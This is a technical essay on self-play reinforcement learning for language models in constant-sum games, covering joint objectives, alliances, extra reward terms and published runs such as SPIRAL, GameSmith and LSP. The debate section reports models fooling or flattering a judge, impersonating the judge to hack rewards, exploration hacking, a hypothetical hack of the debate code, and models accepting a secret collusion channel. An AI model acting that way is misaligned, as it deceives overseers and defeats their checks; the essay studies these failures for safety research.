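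Li and colleagues also test each game by running it from 60 random seeds with random play and from 20 with a program that submits illegal moves. A game passes if the two rewards sum to zero and it penalises an illegal move immediately without crashing. The test rejected none of the 69 game families they ran it on, which could mean either that the fixed code works or that the test is too weak. To find out, they put errors into three games. The test caught all six versions in which the rewards no longer summed to zero.

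The check that the returns add up to zero missed all three versions in which the wrong player won, because 1 and −1 still add up to zero when the program gives them to the wrong seats. Only a comparison with a second, independently written version of each game caught those errors. A constant sum therefore shows that the players cannot increase their combined reward, but not that the rewards go to the better player.

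The training program can still change the sum after the game engine scores the game. In GameSmith, a response of more than 15,360 tokens adds −1.5 to that seat's return. Li and colleagues mention no matching credit for the other seat. Without one, the returns in a game with a single overlong response add up to −1.5, and both seats gain if the network writes less. A developer can catch this by logging R1 + R2 for every game after the last adjustment and before the program subtracts any baseline.

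## More than two seats, or only some seats in training

The proof that the summed return is constant works for any number of seats. If R1 + R2 + … + Rn = c in every episode, the n expected returns also add up to c, whatever parameters each seat uses, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

With more than two seats, however, a smaller group can have a common goal. In a three-seat game, the summed return of seats 1 and 2 is

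J1 + J2 = c − J3,

which rises whenever seat 3's return falls. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, point out that every outcome of a zero-sum game is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. But all the members of a group can gain together if the loser is outside it.

The same equation covers games in which only some seats are trained. The trained seats' summed return is c minus the untrained seats' summed return, so it can vary if even one seat is untrained.

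### Three seats choosing A or B

Each of three seats picks A or B without seeing the other picks. If all three agree, each gets 0. Otherwise the odd one out gets −2 and the other two get 1 each. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this game at half the stakes and traces it to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who used it to show how different three-player zero-sum games are from two-player ones.

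Suppose seats 1 and 2 each play A with probability p, and seat 3 tosses a fair coin.

| Picks of seats 1 and 2 | Probability | Pair's average summed return |
|---|---|---|
| The same | p² + (1 − p)² | 1 |
| Different | 2p(1 − p) | −1 |

If the pair's picks match, seat 3 is the odd one out half the time and pays the pair 2. If they differ, seat 3 agrees with one of them and the other pays 2, of which 1 goes to its partner and 1 to seat 3. The pair's expected summed return is therefore

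1 − 4p(1 − p).

Its slope with respect to p is 8p − 4, which is 2 at p = 0.75. Seat 3's return has a slope of −2 there, so the total stays at zero.

At p = 0.75, if seat 1 alone plays A slightly more often, its return and seat 2's each rise at a rate of 0.5, while seat 3's falls at a rate of 1. In a two-seat game, seat 2's return would have to fall as fast as seat 1's rises.

This goal disappears if one network without a seat label plays all three seats. By symmetry, each seat's expected return is then zero at every p, so each pair's summed return is also always zero. Seats 1 and 2 can gain as a pair only if their play can change without seat 3's play changing in the same way. A seat label allows this because the network could then play A in seats 1 and 2 and B in seat 3, and the pair would collect 2 every game. Freezing seat 3 or giving it a separate network also allows it.

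### Having a common goal and training on it

A program trains seats 1 and 2 on their common goal if it credits the actions of both with the team reward R1 + R2. The update is then the gradient of the pair's summed return. If the program credits each seat only with its own return, the update is ∂1J1 + ∂2J2, which leaves out each seat's effect on its partner's return. As in a two-seat game, this update is half the gradient of the pair's summed return plus a competitive part that depends on J1 − J2.

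The two kinds of credit can push in opposite directions. The table gives slopes with respect to p for two versions of seat 3:

| Seat 3 | p | Team-reward update | Common part of own-return update | Competitive part | Own-return update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always plays A | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Against the coin, seats 1 and 2 always have equal expected returns, so they have nothing to compete over. Against a seat that always plays A, the pair does best if both play B, since seat 3 then loses 2 to them. But a seat that plays B while its partner plays A loses 2, whereas a seat that plays A never loses anything. The own-return update is 4p, which pushes towards A from any p above zero. Both seats end up playing A, and the pair's return is zero.

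Even a team reward doesn't guarantee the best result. Against a seat that always plays A, the pair's summed return is 2 if both play B, 0 if both play A, and −1 if they differ. Its slope in p is 8p − 6, so a pair that starts above p = 3/4 still moves to A. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves the general point with a game of the same form. When all players share one reward, a best joint policy exists and is an equilibrium, so no player can improve on it by changing alone, but other equilibria can be far worse.

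A program can also give each player partial credit for a partner's return. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013) did this in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* to produce colluding players for a simplified three-player Texas hold'em. Each colluder's reward was its own winnings plus λ times its partner's. In the A/B game with seat 3 always playing A, the update at p = 0.5 becomes 2 − 4λ, so the pair moves towards B from that point if λ exceeds 1/2.

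In the poker game, λ = 0.9 worked best of the values they tried. It gave the colluders an average advantage of 53.08 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per game over a strategy trained on the ordinary rewards. The colluders bet in ways that helped each other, without showing each other their cards, and all their bets were legal. For this to work, the partner has to reciprocate. In a population of 14 players, strong colluders won an average of about 36 thousandths of a big blind per game, and a strong ordinary player won 32. A strong player that always treated the seat to its left as a partner, whoever sat there, won only 3.5.

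If the members of a team always get equal returns, it is enough to credit each member with its own return. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play the crewmates in Among Us, where the crew must find and vote out a hidden imposter. Every crewmate gets 1 if the crew wins and −1 if it loses, so any change that raises one crewmate's return raises every crewmate's return.

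Such games are zero-sum between teams, but not necessarily across seats. If four crewmates each get 1 or −1 and the imposter gets the opposite, the five returns add up to 3 when the crew wins and −3 when it loses. A network that played all five seats could raise the total by playing badly as the imposter. Multiplying the imposter's return by four would fix this. OpenAI Five's reward subtraction didn't need this correction, because its two teams were the same size.

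### Training against a frozen copy

In the simplest game where only some seats train, one learner plays a frozen opponent, such as an earlier copy of the network. With y fixed, the learner's expected return J1(x, y) is a function of x alone and stays the same throughout training. Garrido-Merchán proves that a learner whose opponents' policies are fixed faces a single-agent decision problem, and that solving it gives the best response to those opponents. Once the opponents learn too, the learner's problem changes between episodes, and the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply.

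The opponent copy that Li and colleagues hold fixed during each update isn't frozen in this sense, because the next step replaces it.

In High/Low, a learner that faces a frozen copy that plays High with probability 1/2 can raise its expected return from 1/2 to 3/4. If the learner plays both seats in turn, its expected returns from the two seats can total 1.5, because they come from different games. One network that learns from both seats therefore has a joint objective here.

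However, the goal is only to beat that opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that faces a frozen copy playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 learns to play paper every time and earns 0.3 per game on average. It no longer circles as it would in self-play, but it loses every game against an opponent that always plays scissors.

Researchers use this narrowness to look for weaknesses. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train an agent called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bidding game. To test the three-player version, they froze two copies of Solly and trained a separate learner in the third seat to exploit them. Against copies frozen early in Solly's training, the learner earned about 1.0 per round, where winning every round with a successful bid would have earned 2. Against later copies it earned only about 0.25,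 so Solly had become harder to exploit. Solly's average return in self-play couldn't have shown this, because the three seats' returns always add up to zero.

With several opponents, self-play can also prepare a network for the wrong ones, because everyone else in training plays as the learner does. In the A/B game, the own-return update for one unlabelled network in all three seats is 12p − 6, which pushes p away from 1/2 in whichever direction it already leans. Ge and colleagues tested the trained strategies against two fixed opponents who each played A 49% of the time. Self-play from scratch settled on A in 52 of 100 runs and on B in 48. When it started from an exact copy of the opponents' strategy, it settled on A in 48 runs and on B in 52. At the stakes Ge and colleagues used, the runs that settled on A lost about 0.01 per game. A learner that trained directly against the fixed opponents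 chose B every time and won about 0.01 per game.

Ge and colleagues also designed a 30-player game in which self-play fails more badly. Self-play lost 12.67 per game against the fixed opponents, while the learner that trained against them won 1.00. They chose both games to expose self-play's weakness, so the results show that self-play can fail this way but not how often it does.

### Alliances that learning fails to find

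Hughes and colleagues studied situations in which two learners can ally against a third seat. They call such a situation an alliance dilemma if, with the third seat's policy fixed, the other two face a social dilemma. This means both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each has a reason to defect, either to exploit a cooperative partner or to avoid being exploited.

To see how common this is, they generated 1,000 random symmetric three-player games with two actions and payoffs that sum to 1. For each game they tried 11 fixed policies for the third seat, ranging from always playing one action to always playing the other. At least one of these policies created a dilemma in 54% of the games, and more predictable policies created more dilemmas.

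They then ran policy-gradient learners in two such games, with the third seat always playing the same action. The Matching game is a rescaled version of the A/B game. If all three players agree, each gets 1/3. Otherwise the odd one out gets 0 and the other two get 1/2 each. The two learners could get 1/2 each by both choosing the action the third seat doesn't play. Unless they started with exactly that policy, they learned to copy the third seat and got 1/3 each, as the own-return calculation predicts.

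In Odd One Out, the odd one out takes the whole payoff of 1. Neither learner learned to match the third seat, so both picked the other action and got nothing. If both had matched it three quarters of the time, they would have averaged 3/8 each. They could do better still if one picked A and the other B, because the third seat would always match one of them and the pair would get the whole payoff. A shared network would need a seat label to learn this reliably.

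Hughes and colleagues also built a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each of their own colour, and on each turn a player must either give one of these away or discard it. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins 1, which winners share if they tie. Two players who exchange chips can shut out the third and get 1/2 each, but each does better by accepting gifts and giving none. The results, averaged over 10 training runs for the first set-up, were:

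| Players | What they learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent learners | To discard everything | Three-way draw, 1/3 each |
| Two learners and a bot that copies the first learner | The first learner gives chips to the bot | Two-way draw, 1/2 each |
| Two learners that can sign binding contracts and one that can't | The two sign contracts to exchange chips | Two-way draw, the third gets 0 |
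| Three learners that can sign contracts | To compete for partners | Unstable returns |

None of these learners received a team reward. Each was credited only with its own return, but the bot and the contracts meant that cooperation increased that return, because a learner that gave away a chip could count on getting one back. So training can produce an alliance without crediting it directly, if the rules or the other players reward reciprocity. A weaker contract, with a penalty of −1 for breaking it, also led to alliances. That version is no longer constant-sum during training, because no other player gains the point that the contract breaker loses.

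The learners in these experiments had separate networks, so the results don't show what one shared network would do. But with own-return credit, sharing a network doesn't add the missing terms to the update, as the A/B game shows.

More recent work supports the claim that groups often have something to gain. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026) analyses two players who each divide a limited budget among contests against a common adversary. In almost all instances, the two can raise their summed payoff by transferring budget or contests between themselves. The sum can rise while one player loses, so the paper considers separately whether both benefit.

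These gains also depend on how the outsider responds. If seats 1 and 2 in the A/B game settle on B, a learning seat 3 will switch to B too, and the pair's advantage disappears. The pair can prevent this by tossing a shared coin that seat 3 can't see and both playing the result. Seat 3 then guesses wrong half the time, and the pair earns an average of 1 per game. If the partners randomise separately, the most they can guarantee is 0, because their picks sometimes differ.

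A private channel between two seats can therefore be valuable even though the total is constant. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language models such a channel in a four-player bluffing game, and ten of the twelve models accepted it at least 98% of the time. These models were following prompts, not learning from the game's returns. Training language models by self-play is harder to study with more seats. Yuan and colleagues trained MARSHAL only on two-player games and left larger ones to future work, partly because it is harder to assign credit for a result among more players.

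## Reward functions that change, and terms added to the game outcome

So far, the rule that turns a finished game into rewards has stayed fixed throughout training, as it does in chess. But many language-model systems use a second model to judge what the players write, and developers may retrain this judge as the players improve. Let φ stand for the settings of the reward rule, such as the judge's parameters. (This φ is unrelated to the earlier φ, which scored one network against another.) If developers retrain the judge on the players' transcripts, φ depends on θ.

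The result survives if the two returns add up to the same c under every possible φ. A change in θ can affect the summed return directly and through φ:

total slope of S = ∂S/∂θ + ∂S/∂φ × dφ/dθ.

S equals c for every θ and φ, so ∂S/∂θ and ∂S/∂φ are both zero. S therefore stays constant however φ changes in response to the network.

The result fails if the sum of the rewards is constant at any one moment but differs between settings of the network's parameters. Suppose that in High/Low the program resets the winner's prize after each batch to 2 minus the share of High picks. Within a batch, the rewards in every game have the same sum. But if the network keeps playing High with probability p, that sum, S, ends up at about 2 − p, so both seats would gain if the network played Low.

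Ordinary training doesn't optimize this joint objective, because the program computes each update with the current prize held fixed and gives no action credit for its effect on later prizes. The update is (2 − p)p(1 − p), which still pushes towards High. As a network that starts at p = 1/2 learns, the summed return falls from 1.5 towards 1. Evolution strategies could optimize the joint objective if the program let the prize settle before scoring each copy, because the copies' scores would then differ.

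Rewards that depend on the players are common in recent work. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives a general formula for systems in which a Challenger writes problems and a Solver answers them, and the reward in that formula depends on the Solver's parameters. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge evolves along with the Challenger and the Solver. If one network fills every role, φ includes θ, but the test is still whether the two returns have the same sum for all parameters.

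### A judge that can be fooled

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a game with a judge and a zero-sum reward, as a way to supervise AI systems whose answers people can't check unaided. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides who gave the most true and useful information, and each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning. Both agents can use the same weights. To save human time, a trained model can predict the human's verdict in most debates.

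Suppose a judge gives one debater a score of s and the other 1 − s. The scores add up to 1 even if the judge is biased, confused or retrained on misleading transcripts. If the judge instead marks each debater's quality separately, the two marks need not add up to a constant.

Suppose each debater's mark is 0.5, and flattering the judge raises it by 0.2. The program can use the marks directly as rewards, or it can set s to 1/2 plus half the difference between them.

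| Who flatters | Separate marks | Sum | s and 1 − s | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Debater 1 only | 0.7, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1 |
| Both | 0.7, 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

When the judge marks each debater separately, the debaters have a joint objective, which is to flatter the judge. If retraining on their transcripts makes the judge more susceptible, so that flattery adds 0.3 to a debater's mark, the sum in the bottom row rises to 1.6, whereas it stays at 1 under the constant-sum rule.

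But under the s and 1 − s rule, a debater who flatters still gains 0.1 whatever the other does. If f is the probability of flattery, the own-return update has a slope of 0.4 in f with separate marks and 0.2 with the constant sum. The constant sum removes the common part of the gain and leaves the competitive part, so both debaters still learn to flatter. They will stop only if the opponent can make flattery lower the flatterer's reward. If pointing out the flattery lowers that reward by 0.3, a lone flatterer gets 0.3 instead of 0.6 and no longer gains by flattering.

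### What the debate literature claims

Irving and colleagues' central claim about this ability is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, they hope that both agents tell the truth at every equilibrium and that self-play can find one approximately. They tested the claim on images of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The players used tree search to choose pixels, so the experiment didn't show whether a network would learn honesty from self-play.

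The zero-gradient result supports a narrower argument in the same paper, though it doesn't show whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues consider giving both agents extra reward when both are honest, which would make the game non-zero-sum. They reject the idea because nobody has an independent definition of honesty to reward, and the agents could collude on lies that are consistent with each other. With scores of s and 1 − s, the agents can't raise their total reward by colluding.

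They also describe a case in which this protection fails. A sufficiently capable agent might hack the code that runs the debate so that both agents win forever, which would raise the sum from 1 to 2 per debate. They argue that the other agent could win by exposing the attempt, though they admit some unease about relying on this. The strength of the incentive to expose the hack depends on which debates count toward an agent's return. If only the current debate counts, the agent gains at least as much by exposing the hack as by letting it succeed, but if later debates also count, letting it succeed brings many wins.

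In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. Training must have reached an approximate equilibrium, the agent must rarely make mistakes at that equilibrium, its error rate must not drift during use, and the setting must tolerate the remaining errors. A constant sum does not establish any of these conditions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet.

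Two of the problems they discuss resemble collusion. In exploration hacking, a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward, such as a good counterargument, so that training won't reinforce them. This lowers the model's return, so its reason for doing it must come from outside the current game's reward. The other problem is a simulated human judge that deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Under the s and 1 − s rule, such a judge can't raise the debaters' total reward, but it can reward false answers.

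The most direct test with a shared network is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. It trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. As Alice, the model writes a solution, and as Bob, it criticises that solution. A weaker model with frozen parameters votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share r of votes in her favour and Bob's is 1 − r, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

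Without Bob, the model learned to exploit the judge. About 30% of the way through training, some 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's votes reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without Bob.

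The constant sum does not fully explain this. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of critiques, Bob's critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. The two rewards still added up to 1 in every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error.

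In their runs, the competitive reward of 1 − r also overrode the model's cooperative habits and an instruction to be fair. One version of the prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when Bob was as adversarial as with a prompt that asked for the strongest case against Alice.

Even a fair critic doesn't always help the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debates without training the debaters. Adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong answers equally, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and gave no benefit in the other two. It helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge alone, and when the judge checked the critic's claims before believing them. Both conditions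 concern the judge's and critic's abilities, which the sum of the rewards doesn't affect.

### Terms added to the game outcome

Training programs often maximise the game return plus something else. Let B(θ) be the extra terms of both seats added together. In a constant-sum game, the summed objective is

c + B(θ),

so its gradient is ∇B. However small the extra terms are, they alone determine the joint objective.

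A common extra term is an entropy bonus, which keeps a network exploring by rewarding it for spreading its probability over several actions. In High/Low the entropy of the policy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p). At p = 0.75 that is log(1/3), or about −1.10. If each seat gets a bonus of 0.1 times its entropy, then B = 0.2H, and the summed objective has a slope of about −0.22. Both seats would gain if the network played High less often.

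The table compares this with the push from the game itself, again as slopes in p at p = 0.75:

| Source | Common part | Competitive part | Own-return update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy bonus | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Each seat's bonus depends only on that seat's own play, so the update here contains the whole slope of B rather than half of it. Training still moves towards High because the game's term in the update is larger. It stops at θ = 5, where the network plays High 99.3% of the time and the summed objective is 1.008. A network that played High half the time would score 1.139. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the seats have a joint objective, but ordinary training moves away from its maximum.

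GRPO usually also includes a KL penalty to keep the network close to a reference model, normally the original one. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the reference plays High half the time, the penalty in High/Low is a constant minus the entropy, so a weight of 0.1 per seat gives the same slope of −0.22. In a language model, the penalty pulls both seats towards the original model's behaviour, including any tendency to cooperate.

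Rewards for format and length have a similar effect. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, a player whose hidden reasoning has an invalid format receives −1 in place of its entire reward. If this happens to Bob when Alice has earned 0.75, the returns add up to −0.25 instead of 1. Bob also receives a penalty for critiques over the word limit, and the penalty grows with the excess. Both roles therefore gain if the network follows the format and keeps critiques short, although the votes alone are constant-sum.

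Some developers anneal such terms, reducing their weight to zero during training. With an entropy weight of w per seat, High/Low training stops at θ = 1/(2w), so halving the weight from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the stopping point from 5 to 10. Once the weight reaches zero, there is no longer a joint objective, but the network may keep behavior it learned from the extra term if the game's rewards don't train it away.

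An extra term doesn't create a joint objective if one seat gains from it exactly what the other loses, because B is then zero. Some rewards, though, are meant to create a joint objective. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains two agents with a positive-sum reward, so that both gain from responses that are safe but don't refuse harmless requests, and contrasts this with zero-sum debate.

### A quality score for both seats

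*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, by Kuba, Gu and colleagues at Meta, compares a zero-sum game called LSP-Zero (the "Zero" stands for zero-sum) with a version that has a joint objective. One model plays both Challenger and Solver, and a reward model scores each answer. In LSP-Zero, if the answers to a query score V on average, the Solver's average reward is V and the Challenger's is −V, so the Challenger learns to write queries that the Solver answers badly.

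The name describes only the game rewards. Both seats' training losses also include a KL penalty. Kuba and colleagues call this penalty pivotal because it keeps the Challenger from writing meaningless text that makes the Solver fail. By the formula above, the penalty gives the two seats a joint objective, which is to stay close to the original model.

In some experiments, play still degenerated into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most queries in Python, whether or not code was useful. It had found a weakness in the judge, as Bob had with his long critiques. The two players weren't colluding, because the Challenger lost whatever the Solver gained from a Python answer, so the game rewards still added up to zero.

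To prevent this, they added a quality score to both seats' rewards in the version they call LSP. The original model rates each query and answer together from 0 to 7. Two of the seven points depend on the query, such as whether the instruction is clear and specific, and the others on the answer. If the average quality score for a query is Q, the two seats' rewards add up to

(V + Q) + (−V + Q) = 2Q.

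The contested part V cancels, which leaves producing clear queries with helpful answers as the joint objective. Both seats receive the same Q, so it adds nothing to the competitive part of the update, and the common part gains its full gradient. Kuba and colleagues write that training could then continue effectively indefinitely.

They compared the versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. GPT-4o judged each trained model's answers against those of the untrained model. The untrained model would win a third of comparisons with itself, since wins, ties and losses are equally likely. The GRPO model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions.

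| Starting point | GRPO | LSP-Zero | LSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.9% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Model already trained with GRPO | 40.9% (no further training) | 40.0% | 43.1% |

When self-play started from the untrained model, the quality score made a difference of only half a point, too little to show that it helped. The difference was larger when self-play followed GRPO, because LSP-Zero slightly lowered the win rate while LSP raised it by 2.2 points. Much of that gain came from open-ended conversational questions, on which the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. On another set of chatbot queries, LSP made the model worse.

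These results don't directly test whether the quality score prevents the nonsense. The Python habit appeared with a reward model from OpenAssistant, but the comparison used one from Skywork, which Kuba and colleagues found much more reliable. Comparing runs with and without the quality score, both using the OpenAssistant model, would separate the effect of a joint objective from that of a better reward model.

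The published algorithm also multiplies the Challenger's loss by a coefficient. If the coefficient is below 1, the Solver's loss has more weight, so training also pushes the shared network to raise the Solver's return. The network can do this by asking easier questions as well as by answering better.

### What can still act on both seats in SPIRAL

SPIRAL's settings remove most of these terms. Liu and colleagues list both KL coefficients and weight decay as 0, the discount factor as 1, and no entropy bonus. With these settings, B is zero and the summed objective is as flat as the game's own summed return.

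Weight decay is the only item on that list that belongs to the optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into parameter changes. It shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, affecting both seats at once. With plain gradient steps, it works like an added term B(θ) proportional to −θ². In High/Low, a decay of 0.01 balances the game's push at θ ≈ 3.3, so the network settles at playing High about 97% of the time. Nie and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 and a KL weight of 0.05 in their training, which rewarded cooperative solutions rather than self-play wins.

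The rest of SPIRAL's optimiser also changes how both seats play, but it doesn't favour any particular θ as weight decay does. Adam's momentum makes a chance push from one batch keep moving the shared parameters for about ten more steps. The program also goes through each batch twice, and on the second pass the games come from a slightly older network, so the average step is no longer exactly the own-return update. These effects can change which network training reaches, and even which seat wins more often, but the summed return stays at zero for every network they could produce.

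Because the two seats share parameters, a step that makes a winning text from seat 1 more likely also changes what the network writes in seat 2. A habit such as longer reasoning can therefore spread to both seats without raising their total reward. With the KL coefficients at 0, nothing in SPIRAL's objective pulls the model back to its original habits. But the game gives no steady push against habits that don't affect who wins, so a model that was polite to its opponent before training may well remain polite.

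## What published training runs show

Training runs can show whether real systems meet the proof's conditions, and whether networks behave differently when the summed return can vary. The proof itself doesn't need experimental support, because a constant summed return has zero gradient in any network.

SPIRAL meets the conditions. Its algorithm computes one seat's return from the final position and gives the other seat the negative of that return, however the game ended. GameSmith would also meet the conditions if it didn't penalize overlong responses.

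### Why SPIRAL's self-play score stayed flat

Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 steps on tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a trading game. During self-play, the current model played against its version from 16 steps earlier. For comparison, they trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

| Training step | Self-play: wins against its version from 16 steps earlier | Fixed opponent: wins against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite |
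|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| 128 | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| 384 | 50.9% | 62.5% |

When a model plays an identical copy of itself and takes each seat equally often, its expected score is exactly 50%, because every win for one copy is a loss for the other. The self-play score would therefore have stayed near 50% even if the model had learned nothing in 400 steps. Liu and colleagues nevertheless take the steady self-play score as a sign that the opponent stayed challenging, and the rising score against a fixed opponent as a sign that the model was exploiting that opponent.

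Because of the 16-step gap, the newer version can score a little more than half, though the two versions' scores still add up to 100%. If each version beat the one 16 steps earlier 51.7% of the time, and strength accumulated as in the Elo system, the version at step 384 would beat the starting model about 84% of the time. But if the versions were going round in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, it might not beat the starting model at all. The smallest gains are also hard to measure, since it takes about 12,000 games to tell 50.9% from 50% with reasonable confidence.

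Matches against an outside model are more informative. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the average win rate over six games rose from 18.7% before training to 59.5% after it. On the three games used in training, the average rose from 18.2% to 47.1%. The other three games were new to the model. One of them, the dice game Pig, accounts for about 17 of the 41 points gained overall, because the win rate there rose from 0.2% to 99.8%. An instruction-tuned model without SPIRAL's training won 97.6% at Pig and averaged 57.6% over the six games, so much of the improvement may come from learning to follow a game's rules and answer with a valid move.

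Liu and colleagues also give the win rate of each seat in self-play:

| Training step | Seat 1 wins | Seat 2 wins | Wins against Gemini-2.0-Flash | Moves per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.7% | 57.3% | 12.5% | 1.7 |
| 128 | 48.7% | 51.3% | 28.5% | 7.6 |
| 256 | 53.2% | 46.8% | 51.8% | 8.5 |
| 384 | 59.1% | 40.9% | 66.7% | 9.4 |
| 400 | 62.4% | 37.6% | 67.4% | 9.6 |

The Gemini column is probably based on few games, since most of the underlying figures for single games are multiples of one sixteenth. The trend is more reliable than the exact values.

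The two seats' win rates add up to 100% in every row, so they must either leave out draws or split them between the seats. If a draw counts as half a win, seat 1's average return rose from −0.15 to 0.25 and seat 2's fell by the same amount. Judged only by seat 2's results, the model got steadily worse, even though its win rate against Gemini rose fivefold.

The shift towards seat 1 probably happened because the model learned to avoid invalid moves. Tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves to win, so an average of 1.7 moves per game suggests that many early games ended with an invalid move, which the first mover has the first chance to make. Once the model could finish a game, moving first became an advantage. The model learned to keep the game going in both seats, although their summed return was zero throughout.

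Reasoning tests give a better comparison between self-play and fixed opponents. Liu and colleagues trained separate models on the poker game and averaged each model's scores on eight benchmarks. The untrained model scored 34.0%. Training against Mistral-Small-3 gave 29.6%, training against Gemini gave 33.4%, and self-play gave 43.4%. So the model learned more from self-play that carried over to other tasks, even though self-play had no joint objective. This may be because a model that loses every game to a strong opponent gets the same return whatever it does, so it has little to learn from.

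### GameSmith's gains on four models

Li and colleagues first trained four models to imitate a larger model's self-play, then trained them on their own self-play. This second stage used either GameSmith's CRAB baseline or SPIRAL's running averages. The table gives average accuracy on 13 reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Before self-play | After, with CRAB | After, with SPIRAL's baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
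| Qwen3-4B-Base | 62.5% | 64.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 70.3% | 73.1% | 72.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 47.9% | 48.8% | 47.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 65.1% | 65.4% | 64.9% |

All four models improved with CRAB, but two got slightly worse with SPIRAL's baselines. The game outcomes were zero-sum in both cases, so the lack of a joint objective can't explain the difference. Noise in the updates is a more plausible cause, as it is for the collapse of SPIRAL without its baselines. Selection may also explain part of the smallest gains, because Li and colleagues chose a checkpoint from each run, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

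Playing strength was measured separately, on 54 game variants that the models hadn't trained on. Against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the smallest model's share of best-of-three series won rose from 39.7% to 42.5% during self-play. That increase is only about one standard error with 702 series. A second copy of the model, trained only on SPIRAL's three games, started lower and improved more clearly, from 26.7% to 33.5%. Invalid moves and overlong replies counted as losses in these matches, so fewer such mistakes could explain part of either gain.

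### One negotiation game with three objectives

SPIRAL and GameSmith keep the game outcome zero-sum, so they can't show what happens when the summed return varies. The closest to a controlled comparison is *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024). It uses Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a collection of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items and can score at most 10. The players exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items it wants. If the two lists add up exactly to the collection, each player scores the value of its own items. Otherwise both score 0.

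Let X and Y be the two players' scores. Liao and colleagues gave player 1 a reward of X + λY and player 2 a reward of Y + λX, so that

R1 + R2 = (1 + λ)(X + Y) and R1 − R2 = (1 − λ)(X − Y).

λ therefore sets the mix of the two parts of the own-return update. At λ = 1 the players share all rewards, and only the common part remains. At λ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and only the competitive part remains. At λ = 0 each player is rewarded for its own score, and the update contains both parts.

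They trained GPT-3.5 by filtered behaviour cloning, a form of imitation rather than a policy-gradient method. In each of ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself. Each game produced two dialogues, one from each player's point of view, and they fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that scored above the round's average.

| | Shared reward (λ = 1) | Own score (λ = 0) | Strict competition (λ = −1) |
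|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward in self-play | 0.7 to 12.1 | 0.4 to 5.8 | Always 0 |
| Highest possible average | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Average reward with people | 4.6 to 11.6 | 0.8 to 4.9 | Not tested in full |

The average reward under strict competition is always zero, so it can't show whether the models are improving. Liao and colleagues therefore tested the models trained under strict competition in 100 games against GPT-4 after each round, and found no significant improvement.

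The model's failure to learn in this experiment could have causes other than the lack of a joint objective, and SPIRAL's results already count against the idea that a model learns only when there is one.

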